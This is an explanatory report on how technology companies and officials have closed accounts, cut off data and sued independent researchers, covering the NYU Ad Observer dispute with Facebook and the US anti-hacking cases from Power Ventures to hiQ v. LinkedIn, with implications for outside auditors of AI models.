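# Lawsuits and Retaliation Against Independent Technology Researchers, and What They Mean for AI Auditors

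## How outsiders test technology companies, and how companies can stop them

Independent technology researchers study a company's product without working for the company or taking direction from it. They include academics, journalists, nonprofit staff and hobbyists. They mostly check whether a product behaves as its maker claims. For years they studied social media platforms and search engines, and now they also study AI models. An outside person or organization that tests an AI model, or its developer's claims about safety, is called an AI auditor or third-party evaluator.

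Since about 2016, some companies have responded to this work by closing researchers' accounts, cutting off their data and suing them. Public officials have sometimes issued subpoenas and opened investigations too. Critics call such moves retaliation, while companies tend to say they are enforcing their terms of service, and sometimes both are right. Terms of service are the contract a user accepts to use a website, app or AI model.

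Outside testing can give parents evidence beyond a company's internal reviews. In a 2026 study, Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, and her colleagues set up fake teenage and adult profiles on Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube and tested 86 child safety features that the companies promote. Of these, 51 failed, according to Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*. Some never triggered, some did not work, and others were so deep in the settings that an average child would not reach them. The team wrote in a summary for the Social Science Research Council that adult accounts on Snapchat could find and message teen accounts with no restrictions. TikTok replied that its internal review had confirmed that its features work as intended.

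### Methods of outside testing

Edelson's team used test accounts, also known as sock puppets, which let a researcher pose as a user and record what the product does. Because the researcher invents the user, the researcher can change one trait, such as age, and see whether the product behaves differently.

Scraping means collecting data from a website automatically. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, explains in a guide to inspection methods that scraping suits descriptive claims, such as what share of search results contained a certain term. Two nonprofits scraped tweets to study hate speech on X, formerly Twitter, and X Corp. sued them. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* covers the case on appeal.

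In data donation, volunteers send researchers a copy of what a platform shows them, often through a browser extension. Edelson and others, then at New York University, gathered political ads from Facebook users this way, and Facebook closed the team's accounts in 2021. The software can look much like a scraper. Consumer Reports' *Opening Black Boxes* suggests that user consent is sometimes what separates the two.

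Researchers test an AI model by asking it questions and studying the answers. They can ask large numbers of questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program exchange data with another. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, a team at MIT asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost every day and collected more than 16 million responses, Fortune (2025) reported. Researchers can also use the same version as the public. For States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, users in six swing states asked the free version of ChatGPT and Google's AI search basic voter questions. A model may answer differently through an API than it does on the web, a limitation that Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* acknowledged in its own 2024 tests.

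All of these methods depend on something the company controls. A scraper works only while the site serves it pages, and the big platforms limit how fast a visitor can load pages and watch for behavior that looks automated. *Social-HUMINT* (2026), a paper on measuring what people expose about themselves online, notes that the platforms' terms also ban both scraping and fake accounts. Data donation depends on the volunteers' accounts and on page code that the platform can rewrite at any time.

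Companies have even tighter control over AI models. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the leading models require an account, unlike search engines, and that their outputs are not publicly visible as many social media posts are. Models that anyone can download are the exception, since researchers can run them on their own machines, with no account for the company to close. A company can also change its product during a study. According to CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, in February 2026, between two rounds of the States United tests, Google's AI stopped summarizing answers to election questions for users in private browsing mode and gave them only links.

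Researchers could ask the company for data instead. Several platforms run official research APIs, and a European Union law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest ones to give qualifying researchers access to public data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) used one fake account on TikTok and one on Instagram to record over 4,000 posts that the platforms recommended around elections, then looked for the same posts through the official tools. Up to about half of the posts were missing, as were up to about 83% of the contextual details attached to posts. The sample was small, and both companies have since revised what they provide, but the comparison would have been impossible without the fake accounts. Official access also lets the company decide who gets in, what they see and when it ends. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) calls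 this "independence by permission", a phrase borrowed from the researcher Michael Wagner.

### The companies' reasons

Companies have serious reasons to want this control, and one is privacy. In the best-known case, an academic used an app to gather data on millions of Facebook users, and in 2018 it emerged that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, held that data. Facebook then sharply restricted the API that many honest researchers relied on.

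Platforms also run a legal risk if they ignore scrapers. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2023), a group of regulators said that publicly visible personal information is still subject to privacy law in most jurisdictions. They said platforms must protect this information from unlawful scraping, and that a mass scraping incident can count as a reportable data breach. IT World Canada reported that the steps the regulators expected included enforcing terms that prohibit scraping. After talks with the industry, 17 authorities issued a follow-up, which the Swiss regulator, the FDPIC, announced in its *Concluding Statement on Data Scraping* (2024).

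Companies also face real abuse. LinkedIn accused two software firms of running millions of fake accounts to harvest its members' profiles. It said it usually caught the accounts within hours, but by then they could already have copied hundreds of profiles. In September 2026, a federal judge finalized a deal that requires the firms to stop (Smalley, 2026, *LinkedIn wins court order blocking mass scraping of user data*). Automated visitors can also slow a site down or knock it offline, as Tori Noble concedes on Techdirt while defending scraping.

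For AI developers, the harder problem is telling researchers from abusers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy the abilities of its model Claude. The MIT election study also produced more than 16 million responses, though spread over a dozen models, so the number of requests doesn't distinguish research from abuse. The content of the requests may not either, since testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests requires making some. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling the two apart is the main difficulty with their proposal to give researchers more protection, but they think outside reviewers could solve it.

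How much these reasons justify depends on the research method. Privacy is a strong objection to mass scraping but a much weaker one to test accounts, because an invented user has no personal data to expose, although the account still sees real people's posts. It hardly applies to a researcher who asks a chatbot about polling places. Companies have also sometimes applied the principle unevenly. Facebook cited privacy when it restricted the data available to researchers, while giving private companies less restricted data for free, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025). A company that decides who may test its product also has an interest in the result. Security and privacy are good reasons to have rules for outside testers, but they don't show that the company alone should judge whether testers have followed them.

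### Methods of retaliation

The table sets out what a company, or an official, can do to a researcher under US law.

| Method | Who can use it | What they must prove | What it costs the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts and data feeds | The company alone | Nothing | Access, and sometimes fees already paid |
| Anti-hacking claims | The company in a private suit; prosecutors | Access to a computer without authorization or beyond it; in a private suit, also a loss | Legal fees and damages; in a prosecution, possibly prison |
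| Contract claims | The company whose terms the researcher accepted | A binding contract, a breach and resulting harm | Legal fees, damages, an order to stop |
| Claims over published findings | The company or person the findings concern | A false statement that caused financial loss or harmed a reputation | Legal fees, damages, pressure to withdraw the work |
| Subpoenas and state action | Parties to a lawsuit; attorneys general and other agencies | No wrongdoing at the outset, only a request relevant to a lawful case or inquiry | Legal fees; disclosure of emails, drafts and sources |

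Unlike a lawsuit, closing a researcher's account does not involve a judge. Longpre and colleagues describe an artist whose tests of the image generator Midjourney led to repeated suspensions, and they put the cost of such suspensions without refunds at hundreds of dollars. That direct loss is small compared with the loss of the research that needed the account. A company can also gain leverage without closing accounts. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* suggests that researchers who depend on an official data feed may hesitate to publish work based on scraping.

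Anti-hacking claims rest mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which allows both prosecutions and private suits. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. In contract cases, the company's usual obstacle is proving harm, because courts award little for a breach that caused no loss. Some contracts avoid this problem by specifying liquidated damages, a sum set in advance that is owed for a breach. Companies that sue over published findings typically claim business disparagement, which requires a false statement about a business that caused it financial loss. State agencies can often issue a civil investigative demand, an order to hand over documents before anyone has filed a lawsuit.

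### How a defendant can win a lawsuit and still be ruined

A civil suit starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff says what the defendant did and what the court should do about it. Plaintiffs often have some choice of court and may file where they expect the most favorable treatment, which the Congressional Research Service's *Lawsuits Against the Federal Government* calls forum shopping. In federal court the defendant then generally has 21 days to respond, according to the U.S. Courts guide for journalists, so a researcher who is sued has to find a lawyer and the money to pay one in that time.

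The defendant's best early chance to end a lawsuit is a motion to dismiss. In it, the defendant argues that they broke no law even if the facts in the complaint are true, as the National Women's Law Center explains, or that the complaint has some other legal defect. The motion does little against a false accusation, because at this stage the judge assumes the company's version of the facts is true. If a company falsely alleges that a researcher's scraper slowed its servers, the researcher has to wait to disprove it. Getting only some of the claims dismissed may not help much, because discovery can still follow.

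Discovery is the exchange of evidence. Each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath in depositions, as U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* describes. A researcher may have to hand over years of email, unpublished drafts and the names of volunteers or sources, and a lawyer has to read all of it first. Unlike a large company, a doctoral student or a five-person nonprofit has no legal department to do this work. In American courts, each side ordinarily pays its own lawyers whoever wins, so even a defendant who wins completely can be left with the legal bill for discovery.

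After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge can grant when no factual dispute remains and the law clearly favors one side. Otherwise, the case goes to trial, where the plaintiff only has to show that its claims are more likely true than not. The overwhelming majority of cases end before trial, by a judge's order or by settlement. Settlement terms often stay private, so the public may never learn what a researcher gave up to settle. While a case is pending, a judge can also issue a preliminary injunction, which orders the defendant to stop an activity. The injunction can last until after trial, so for research on an election it has much the same effect as losing the case.

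Some states have tried to shorten the process for suits aimed at speech on public issues. California's law against such suits, known as SLAPPs ("strategic lawsuits against public participation"), lets the defendant move to strike the claims early, freezes discovery in the meantime and awards legal fees to a defendant who wins (Tate, *California's Anti-SLAPP Legislation*). Even when a case ends early this way, defending it is expensive. When Maury Blackman sued over published reporting, the journalist Jack Poulson, the newsletter company Substack and the nonprofit Tech Inquiry won such motions in February 2025. They then asked the court to make Blackman pay the more than $734,000 the motions had cost them: $157,425.75 for Poulson, $516,477.61 for Substack and $60,820 for Tech Inquiry, according to a filing posted by the digital rights group EFF (2025).

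### Three tests of a protection

Laws, court rulings and company promises all offer researchers some protection. Three questions help to tell how much each is worth:

1. Did it end the threat?
2. Did it do so at a cost and speed the researcher could bear?
3. Did it keep or restore access to the product?

A legal protection can defeat a lawsuit without helping defendants who can't afford to fight until the ruling. The California motions ended the claims against Poulson, Substack and Tech Inquiry in the trial court, but a defendant without savings, insurance or a free lawyer might have had to settle before then. Fee awards only partly solve this problem, because defendants have to find the money first and are reimbursed later.

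Access should be assessed separately from legal risk because a court victory rarely restores a researcher's account. Safe harbors, which are promises not to punish good-faith research that meets set conditions, can leave the same problem unsolved. A company can promise not to sue a researcher and still suspend the researcher's account, so Longpre and colleagues ask AI developers for two separate commitments, one against legal action and one against suspension.

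## Closing accounts and cutting off data

Facebook's dispute with researchers at New York University (NYU) is the best-documented case of a platform closing researchers' accounts. The two sides argued for a year about a browser extension. Facebook then cut off the researchers' access to other data, which they needed more, but left the extension running.

### The Ad Observer extension

The extension grew out of one that the newsroom ProPublica released in September 2017. At the time, people could see only the political ads that Facebook showed them. Volunteers installed ProPublica's tool, which copied the ads in their feeds and put the political ones in a public database. In 2019 Facebook blocked the tool from collecting information on how advertisers had targeted those ads. Researchers at NYU later took over the project, as Julia Angwin, who had led the ProPublica team, recalls in The Markup's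 *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021).

Laura Edelson, then a doctoral student, and Damon McCoy, a computer science professor, ran the new version, Ad Observer. It copied the ads that volunteers saw on Facebook and YouTube, the name and page of each advertiser, and whatever the platform disclosed about the targeting, such as that an advertiser wanted to reach "married men". The team published the results on a website called Ad Observatory, along with data from Facebook's public archive of political ads, the Ad Library, which left out the targeting. The donated ads also let the team check the archive. In *Testimony of Laura Edelson, NYU Cybersecurity for Democracy*, Edelson (2021) told a House subcommittee that data from 16,000 volunteers had shown that more than 100,000 political ads were missing from it.

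On October 16, 2020, less than three weeks before the presidential election, Facebook sent the team a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it turn off the extension and delete the data within 45 days. The company said the project, which then had about 6,500 volunteers, violated the ban on bulk data collection in its terms of service, according to Fox Business' *Facebook seeks shutdown of NYU research into political ad targeting* (2020). Edelson publicly refused. NYU backed her, according to Washington Square News' *Facebook disables accounts used by NYU political advertising researchers* (2021), and 51 organizations and 29 individuals asked Facebook to withdraw the letter (Consumer Federation of America's *Facebook*, 2020). Facebook took no action when the deadline passed on November 30, and talks continued until the last week of July 2021.

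### The closures of August 3, 2021

On August 3, Facebook closed the accounts of Edelson, McCoy and a lead engineer on the project. Hours earlier, Edelson had told the company that she and McCoy were studying how disinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol had spread on Facebook, according to the researchers' own lawyers in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, NYU, Knight Institute Condemn Facebook’s Effort to Squelch Independent Research*. The timing suggests the study prompted the closures, but doesn't prove it, because Facebook had been threatening to act for more than nine months over something else.

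Facebook had no professional accounts for researchers, so Edelson and McCoy used their personal ones to reach the Ad Library's API and CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool for tracking how public posts spread. They lost access to both when Facebook closed their accounts. The Ad Library was the team's main source, since its 16,000 volunteers saw only a tiny share of the millions of political ads that run in a year. Ad Observatory went down, along with a private tool the team had built for civil society groups to monitor misinformation and hate. More than two dozen other researchers and journalists also lost data they had been getting through the team, including data for work on vaccine misinformation.

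### Facebook's case

Facebook published its reasons the same day in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (Clark, 2021). Mike Clark, a product director, wrote that the team had scraped the site in breach of its terms, using an extension programmed to evade the company's detection systems. He said the extension had collected usernames, links to profiles and some information not publicly viewable. It had also collected data about people who had neither installed it nor consented, and the team had put the data in a public archive. Clark said that Facebook had warned the researchers in the summer of 2020 and had since offered them a data set on ad targeting in the 2020 election, which it considered more comprehensive than theirs, but they had declined.

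The Cambridge Analytica scandal lay behind this. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that it had deceived users about their control over their personal information (FTC, 2019). *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* (Carroll, 2021) reproduces a statement in which Facebook spokesman Andy Stone drew the comparison directly, saying the company had paid that fine because a developer had scraped data "under the auspices of" research.

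Parts of the order that came with the settlement give some support to Facebook's caution. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) requires Facebook to run a privacy program that protects "covered information", which includes an individual consumer's name or user ID. Facebook must monitor whether outside apps that obtain such information follow its platform terms, and act against those that don't. If it confirms that someone has collected the information of 500 or more users in breach of those terms, it has 30 days to assess the risk. The order exempts transfers that users start themselves through a data portability standard, but a browser extension doesn't obviously qualify. A cautious company lawyer could reasonably worry about a tool that copied names from Facebook into a public database.

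Clark went further and wrote that Facebook had closed the accounts "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order". Many readers took that to mean the company had no choice, but its spokesman Joe Osborne soon acknowledged to Wired that it did. The order required Facebook to have a privacy program, and that program, rather than the order itself, prohibited what the researchers were doing.

The FTC also objected. On August 5 Samuel Levine, acting director of its Bureau of Consumer Protection, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, Levine (2021) called the company's insinuation inaccurate and said that the order allowed Facebook to make exceptions for honest research that serves the public. He added that officials would have told Facebook this if it had contacted the agency first, as it had promised to do about significant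 developments. The order's wording supports him. It requires Facebook to enforce its terms according to the severity of the violation, the violator's malicious conduct or history, and the law, so Facebook can treat a university project differently from a data broker. The order's consent rule restricts what Facebook shares, and Jonathan Mayer, a Princeton professor and former government technologist, pointed out that it doesn't stop users from volunteering what they see.

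According to Edelson, the people who had not consented were advertisers, such as ExxonMobil or Biden for President. An advertiser on Facebook needs a public page, and Facebook already published the names of political advertisers in the Ad Library. "Those are, technically speaking, Facebook user names," she said in CJR's *Facebook’s excuses for shutting down research ring hollow* (2021). Facebook had also suggested that the extension could expose people who liked or commented on an ad. In a letter to Zuckerberg on August 6, three senators asked for evidence of this, since researchers had confirmed that the extension copied nothing outside the frame of the ad (U.S. Senate, 2021). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension twice before recommending it. Mozilla reported in *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* that the extension collected ads and targeting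 data but no personal posts and nothing about users' friends.

Clark was right that some of the data was not public, because Facebook shows each user a personal explanation of why they are seeing an ad. But the volunteers who were shown these explanations chose to share them. On the public evidence, the comparison with Cambridge Analytica fails, because that scandal arose from an app that took information about its users' friends without the friends' knowledge, through an API that Facebook had opened to developers.

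Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the FTC, made a better argument for Facebook. He argued that something can always go wrong with an outside tool, however carefully its makers test it, and that the 2019 order made any leak more dangerous for a company with "a giant target on its back". Mayer saw no legal case against Facebook over the NYU research and thought the company could have asked the FTC for guidance. Rebekah Tromble, a professor at George Washington University, accepted that the risk existed but replied in *Facebook, NYU, and the “risks” of public interest research* (2021) that every outside use of Facebook data carries the same risk, including use by the many businesses that the company approves for API access. Facebook could have reduced the risk by requiring independent audits and security tests of research tools. Levine's letter doesn't fully resolve Chilson's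 concern, because the FTC could permit an exception and still punish Facebook if something went wrong. Tromble concedes that the FTC would never promise leniency.

Closing the researchers' accounts didn't stop the extension from collecting data, so it was an odd response if the extension was the danger. Edelson argued that a company worried about the extension would have sued, blocked it technically or tried to get it removed from the browser stores. Facebook may have closed the accounts to pressure the team into withdrawing the extension. If so, it was withholding access to one source of data to stop researchers from collecting another.

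The alternative data that Facebook offered had gaps too. Citing press reports, the senators noted that it covered only the three months before the November 2020 election and left out ads seen by fewer than 100 people. Ads aimed at very small groups could therefore be missing. Data that Facebook selects is also a poor check on whether Facebook's own archive is complete.

### The project after the closures

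Facebook had still not restored the accounts when Edelson testified on September 28, 2021. The team found a way around the ban and relaunched Ad Observatory on August 3, 2022, exactly a year after the closures, with political ads from Facebook and Instagram (NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *New, enhanced AdObservatory.org provides transparency & insights on digital political spending* (2022)). Edelson said the data came "through other channels", which she would not name. "I'm scared of getting sued," she told Politico (*Fight over online political ads heats up ahead of midterms* (2022)). Meta, Facebook's parent company, said that the team's work still broke its terms, but would not say whether the new database did. In May 2022, Meta had given researchers it approved more of its data on political ads, which let them study some of what Ad Observer had been built to reveal.

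After Edelson moved to Northeastern University, she and McCoy still needed a research partner to get them data, according to WHYY's *How external researchers struggle to understand the ‘black box’ of Facebook*. The project appears to have stopped around 2024. A volunteer's comment in Mozilla's *Reviews for Ad Observer* quotes a notice from the team that it was mothballing Ad Observatory because of a "funding shortfall", but nothing public connects the shortfall to the ban.

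### Instagram, Twitter and CrowdTangle

Facebook got a similar project in Germany shut down without closing any accounts. In March 2020 the Berlin nonprofit AlgorithmWatch released a browser add-on that recorded what volunteers saw in their Instagram feeds, and about 1,500 people installed it over 14 months. The data suggested that Instagram favored pictures showing certain kinds of bodies and that politicians reached more people with pictures without text. Facebook disputed both findings. In May 2021 it asked for a meeting, said the project broke its ban on automated collection and warned that it would move to "more formal engagement" unless AlgorithmWatch resolved the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue. On July 13 it ended the project and deleted its data, though media partners kept anonymized copies. It said an organization of its size could not risk a court fight with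 a company worth a trillion dollars.

Facebook denied making any such threat. In a statement printed in Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook*, it said it had contacted the group so that the research could continue within the rules. Its privacy objection was stronger here than in the NYU case. Instagram feeds are full of ordinary people's photos, and Facebook argued that collecting them without consent violated the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. AlgorithmWatch replied that its server deleted such data on arrival. That would greatly limit the harm, but the GDPR covers collection as well as storage, so the reply doesn't settle the legal question. The project ended before any court considered it.

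Twitter's cut-off in 2023 affected far more people. Two years earlier, Twitter had been the most open of the large platforms, letting approved academics collect up to 10 million tweets a month for free. Tromble, who had found the company hard to work with, said its newer staff were much more accommodating. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and in February 2023 the company announced the end of free API access. Musk said scammers' bots were abusing the free API. Wired reported the next month that packages for large-scale users would start at $42,000 a month. In May, Twitter introduced a cheaper plan at $5,000 a month for one million tweets, a tenth of the earlier free allowance for academics.

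CrowdTangle was one of the main ways journalists and researchers could see which posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. In 2021, Edelson testified that most disinformation researchers seemed unable to get access to it. Around the same time, Facebook began to scale the tool back. *Facebook's gutting of CrowdTangle* treats this as part of the same pattern as the pressure on AlgorithmWatch's own project and on NYU's. Meta shut CrowdTangle on August 14, 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, despite a campaign by Mozilla and other groups to keep it open until the following January. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, showed how many times people had viewed a post, a figure that Edelson had complained was missing from CrowdTangle. But researchers had to apply for access, and most commercial newsrooms did not qualify.

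The last two cases are much harder to call retaliation. Twitter charged everyone, including businesses, and had an obvious commercial reason to. Meta could say that it was replacing an old product with a better one. Neither company had to accuse researchers of anything, so they had no accusation to rebut, unlike the researchers at NYU. Yet these decisions ended more research access than closing three accounts did. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would find a general price rise or a discontinued product easier to defend than a ban on its critics.

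### Why researchers have little recourse

A company can close a researcher's account without going to court. A researcher who objects has to sue, and US law usually offers few grounds for doing so. The company drafted the contract that governs the account, and that contract typically lets it suspend users who break its rules. The company can also change the rules. AlgorithmWatch noted that Facebook could change its terms on 30 days' notice to prohibit almost any study. The First Amendment limits what the government may do to speech but does not require a private company to serve its critics.

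Suspended users who sue often face a defense under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms' decisions about what to publish and remove. In 2021 a California appeals court relied on it to reject a suit by the journalist Meghan Murphy, whom Twitter had banned, even though Murphy argued that the ban broke Twitter's promises to users. Researchers who lose a free data feed have an even weaker claim, as they may have no contract entitling them to it. The law differs in the European Union because of the Digital Services Act.

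Edelson and McCoy had better legal help than most researchers could expect, from the Knight First Amendment Institute and the law firm Ballard Spahr, but they still had to lobby Facebook for reinstatement. The FTC could not reinstate them either. Levine wrote that it was "not our role to resolve individual disputes between Facebook and third parties", and his letter contained no instruction to restore anyone's access.

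Public criticism had some effect. EFF wrote that the outcry over the 2020 letter had made Facebook seem likely to back down, and the extension kept running through the election. In 2021, reporters and the FTC refuted the claim that the order had forced Facebook to disable the researchers' accounts. Facebook still left the misleading sentence in its post, and when a reporter asked why, a spokesperson replied without answering the question, according to Ars Technica's *Facebook falsely claims FTC forced it to disable NYU researchers’ accounts* (2021).

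None of this got the accounts restored. More than 250 people signed an open letter calling for Facebook to restore them, and the senators asked Zuckerberg whether it would do so in light of Levine's letter. The researchers' lawyers also asked for a lasting exception in Facebook's terms for research that protects privacy and serves the public interest (Knight First Amendment Institute (2021)). They had first requested one in 2018, before Ad Observer existed.

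## Anti-hacking and anti-circumvention law

Facebook never sued the NYU researchers, but if it had, it could have accused them of hacking as well as breach of contract. Companies can make such accusations under two federal laws: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits accessing computers without permission, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits getting past digital locks on copyrighted works. Since 2020, judges and officials have made both laws less dangerous for researchers who merely break a company's rules, but they have done much less for those who continue after the company tells them to stop.

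### What the CFAA prohibits

Congress passed its first computer crime law in 1984 and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) two years later. The provision that matters most to researchers applies to anyone who obtains information by deliberately using a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". This provision originally covered only certain financial information, but it now covers at least all information on every computer that connects to the internet, according to the Supreme Court in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

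The CFAA doesn't define "without authorization". It defines "exceeds authorized access" as using permitted access to get or change information that the person is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". Roughly, the first phrase covers outsiders with no permission, and the second covers insiders who go beyond their permission. Neither makes clear whether people who break a website's rules still have permission to use it, and judges disagreed about this for decades.

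A violation can bring a fine or up to 10 years in prison. Anyone who suffers damage or loss from one can also sue for money and a court order. In most private suits, the plaintiff has to show losses of at least $5,000 within one year. The other grounds for suing involve harms such as physical injury or a threat to public safety, which research on a website or chatbot would rarely cause.

Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offense, assessing the damage and restoring the system, and revenue lost to interrupted service. Fifty hours of investigation by an engineer whose time costs $100 an hour would reach the $5,000 threshold. But in *Van Buren* the Supreme Court observed that the definitions focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files. A company that spent $5,000 investigating a harmless scraper therefore can't be sure it has a claim. A judge dismissed X Corp.'s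 CFAA claim against the Center for Countering Digital Hate for lack of technological harm.

### Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016)

Power Ventures ran a website where people could manage their contacts from several social networks. In December 2008 it offered $100 to the first 100 users who brought in 100 friends. With users' permission, its software sent invitations through their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent the company a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address. Power switched to other addresses and carried on, and Facebook sued.

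The case reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, where many technology companies are based. The court had already decided in *United States v. Nosal* that breaking the rules on how to use a computer was not in itself hacking, as *Once Again, LinkedIn Can't Use CFAA To Stop Unwanted Scraping* (2022), on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts. In the Power case, it held that the company could reasonably have thought its users' consent was enough until Facebook's letter arrived. The judges compared Power to someone who has a friend's permission to open a safe deposit box but walks into the bank with a shotgun, and whom the bank can throw out despite the friend's permission.

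Facebook met the $5,000 threshold by counting the time its employees spent investigating and responding. The courts also held Power's founder, Steven Vachani, personally liable, so individual researchers may be at risk as well as their institutions.

The ruling depended on the letter. In a footnote, the judges wrote that getting around an IP block would not be enough on its own, because a blocked user may never learn of the block or may think someone else caused it. They didn't decide how clear a warning has to be, or whether a form email suspending an account would be enough.

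The Power ruling may also apply to data donation. Facebook's October 2020 letter to the NYU team resembled the one it had sent to Power, and under the ruling, the volunteers' consent would not necessarily have protected the researchers. But Power's own computers had logged in to Facebook as its users, whereas Ad Observer copied ads that a volunteer's browser had already loaded. This difference seems important because the NYU team's software didn't need to enter Facebook's computers to see the ads, but no court decided the point.

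### Sandvig v. Barr (2020)

Civil rights groups have long tested landlords by sending them pairs of applicants who differ only in race. To run similar tests on job sites, researchers need fake profiles, which the sites' terms usually prohibit. In 2016 Christian Sandvig, then at the University of Michigan, sued the US government together with three other academics and the publisher of The Intercept. With help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), they argued that the First Amendment barred the government from treating such research as a crime.

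Their fear was plausible. The Supreme Court later noted that Justice Department testimony in the case indicated that prosecutors could bring charges over terms-of-service violations that caused only trivial harm.

In March 2020, federal district judge John Bates in Washington ruled that the two remaining plaintiffs, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove of Northeastern University, would not violate the CFAA by creating fake accounts on job sites. He wrote that making it a crime to breach a site's terms "risks turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction" (quoted in Farella Braun + Martel's *What Recent Rulings in 'hiQ v. LinkedIn' and Other Cases Say*).

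This was the result the researchers needed, but the ruling was narrow. Because Bates found that the CFAA didn't cover the research, he did not decide whether the First Amendment would protect it. A district court's interpretation doesn't bind other judges. And the plaintiffs had sued the government, so the job sites could still close the plaintiffs' accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

### Van Buren v. United States (2021)

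The Supreme Court took up the same question a year later in the case of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia. In an FBI sting, an acquaintance offered Van Buren about $5,000 to look up a license plate. Van Buren ran the search in a police database using his own valid login, but his department allowed such searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

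The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that the Court reversed the conviction 6–3. Much of the argument was about the word "so" in "not entitled so to obtain". The government read it to include any limit on the circumstances in which a person may get information, such as a workplace rule. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, read it to mean only "by using a computer that the person may access". Under her reading, an employee who may open Folder Y but not Folder X violates the CFAA by taking a file from Folder X, but not by taking one from Folder Y, even for a forbidden purpose. Van Buren could open the database, so he had not exceeded his access.

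Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which someone either can or can't enter a computer or an area within it. She added that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of people who check sports scores at work or use a pseudonym on Facebook. One brief she cited, on online civil rights testing, came from a group that included Karrie Karahalios, one of the original *Sandvig* plaintiffs. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that whether someone is entitled to something ordinarily depends on the circumstances.

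The Court did not define a gate, and in footnote 8 it declined to decide whether the test "turns only on technological (or 'code-based') limitations" or also covers limits in contracts and policies. Schneier, in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA*, found this confusing because he thought the rest of the opinion had answered the question. An analysis on Lawfare also found it puzzling at first, then suggested that the Court had made the CFAA a trespass law and left later cases to decide what counts as a closed gate. EFF argued that companies could not easily use the footnote to make breaking their rules a crime through clever drafting, because the Court had rejected a similar argument from the government.

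EFF's reading fits the opinion better. If a ban on pseudonyms counted as a gate, the law would again produce the absurd results the Court described. A written rule such as "you may not use this site to collect data" limits what a visitor does inside. A complete ban, such as "you may not use this site," looks much more like a closed gate, even without a technical block. A researcher who receives a cease-and-desist letter faces the second kind of rule. Schneier notes that the ruling doesn't protect former employees whose access an employer has revoked, and a company would argue the same about a user it has banned.

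### hiQ v. LinkedIn (2017–2022)

hiQ Labs sold employers predictions about which of their staff might quit, based on profiles that LinkedIn members had made public. LinkedIn sent it a cease-and-desist letter in May 2017. hiQ sued two weeks later, and a judge ordered LinkedIn to stop blocking it while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in 2019. The Supreme Court then told it to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*, and in April 2022 it reached the same result.

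The "pivotal" question, according to the law firm Goodwin (2022), was whether hiQ's scraping after the letter was "without authorization". In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2022), the Ninth Circuit divided computers into those open to everyone, those that need permission the user has, and those that need permission the user lacks. A public web page is open to everyone, so there is no permission to grant or withhold. If its owner turns one visitor away, the court reasoned, that is a ban rather than a lack of authorization. Power's case was different because its software had gone behind Facebook's login.

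hiQ v. LinkedIn is the best appeals ruling for researchers who scrape public pages, because under it, scraping them probably isn't hacking, even after a cease-and-desist letter. But the decision was preliminary, so hiQ only had to raise "serious questions" about the law, not prove that it was right. hiQ also won continued access, which almost no researcher has managed, because LinkedIn's blocking threatened to drive it out of business and may have unlawfully interfered with its customer contracts. Few researchers could make those arguments, since a university team usually has neither a business nor customers.

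hiQ later lost on other grounds. In the fall of 2022 the district judge ruled that LinkedIn's user agreement enforceably banned scraping and fake profiles, as the National Law Review's *LinkedIn’s Data Scraping Battle with hiQ Labs Ends with Proposed Judgment* reports. The judge also decided to penalize hiQ for failing to preserve evidence. By then hiQ was defunct, according to Neuburger (2022), in *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case*, and the court approved a settlement on December 8.

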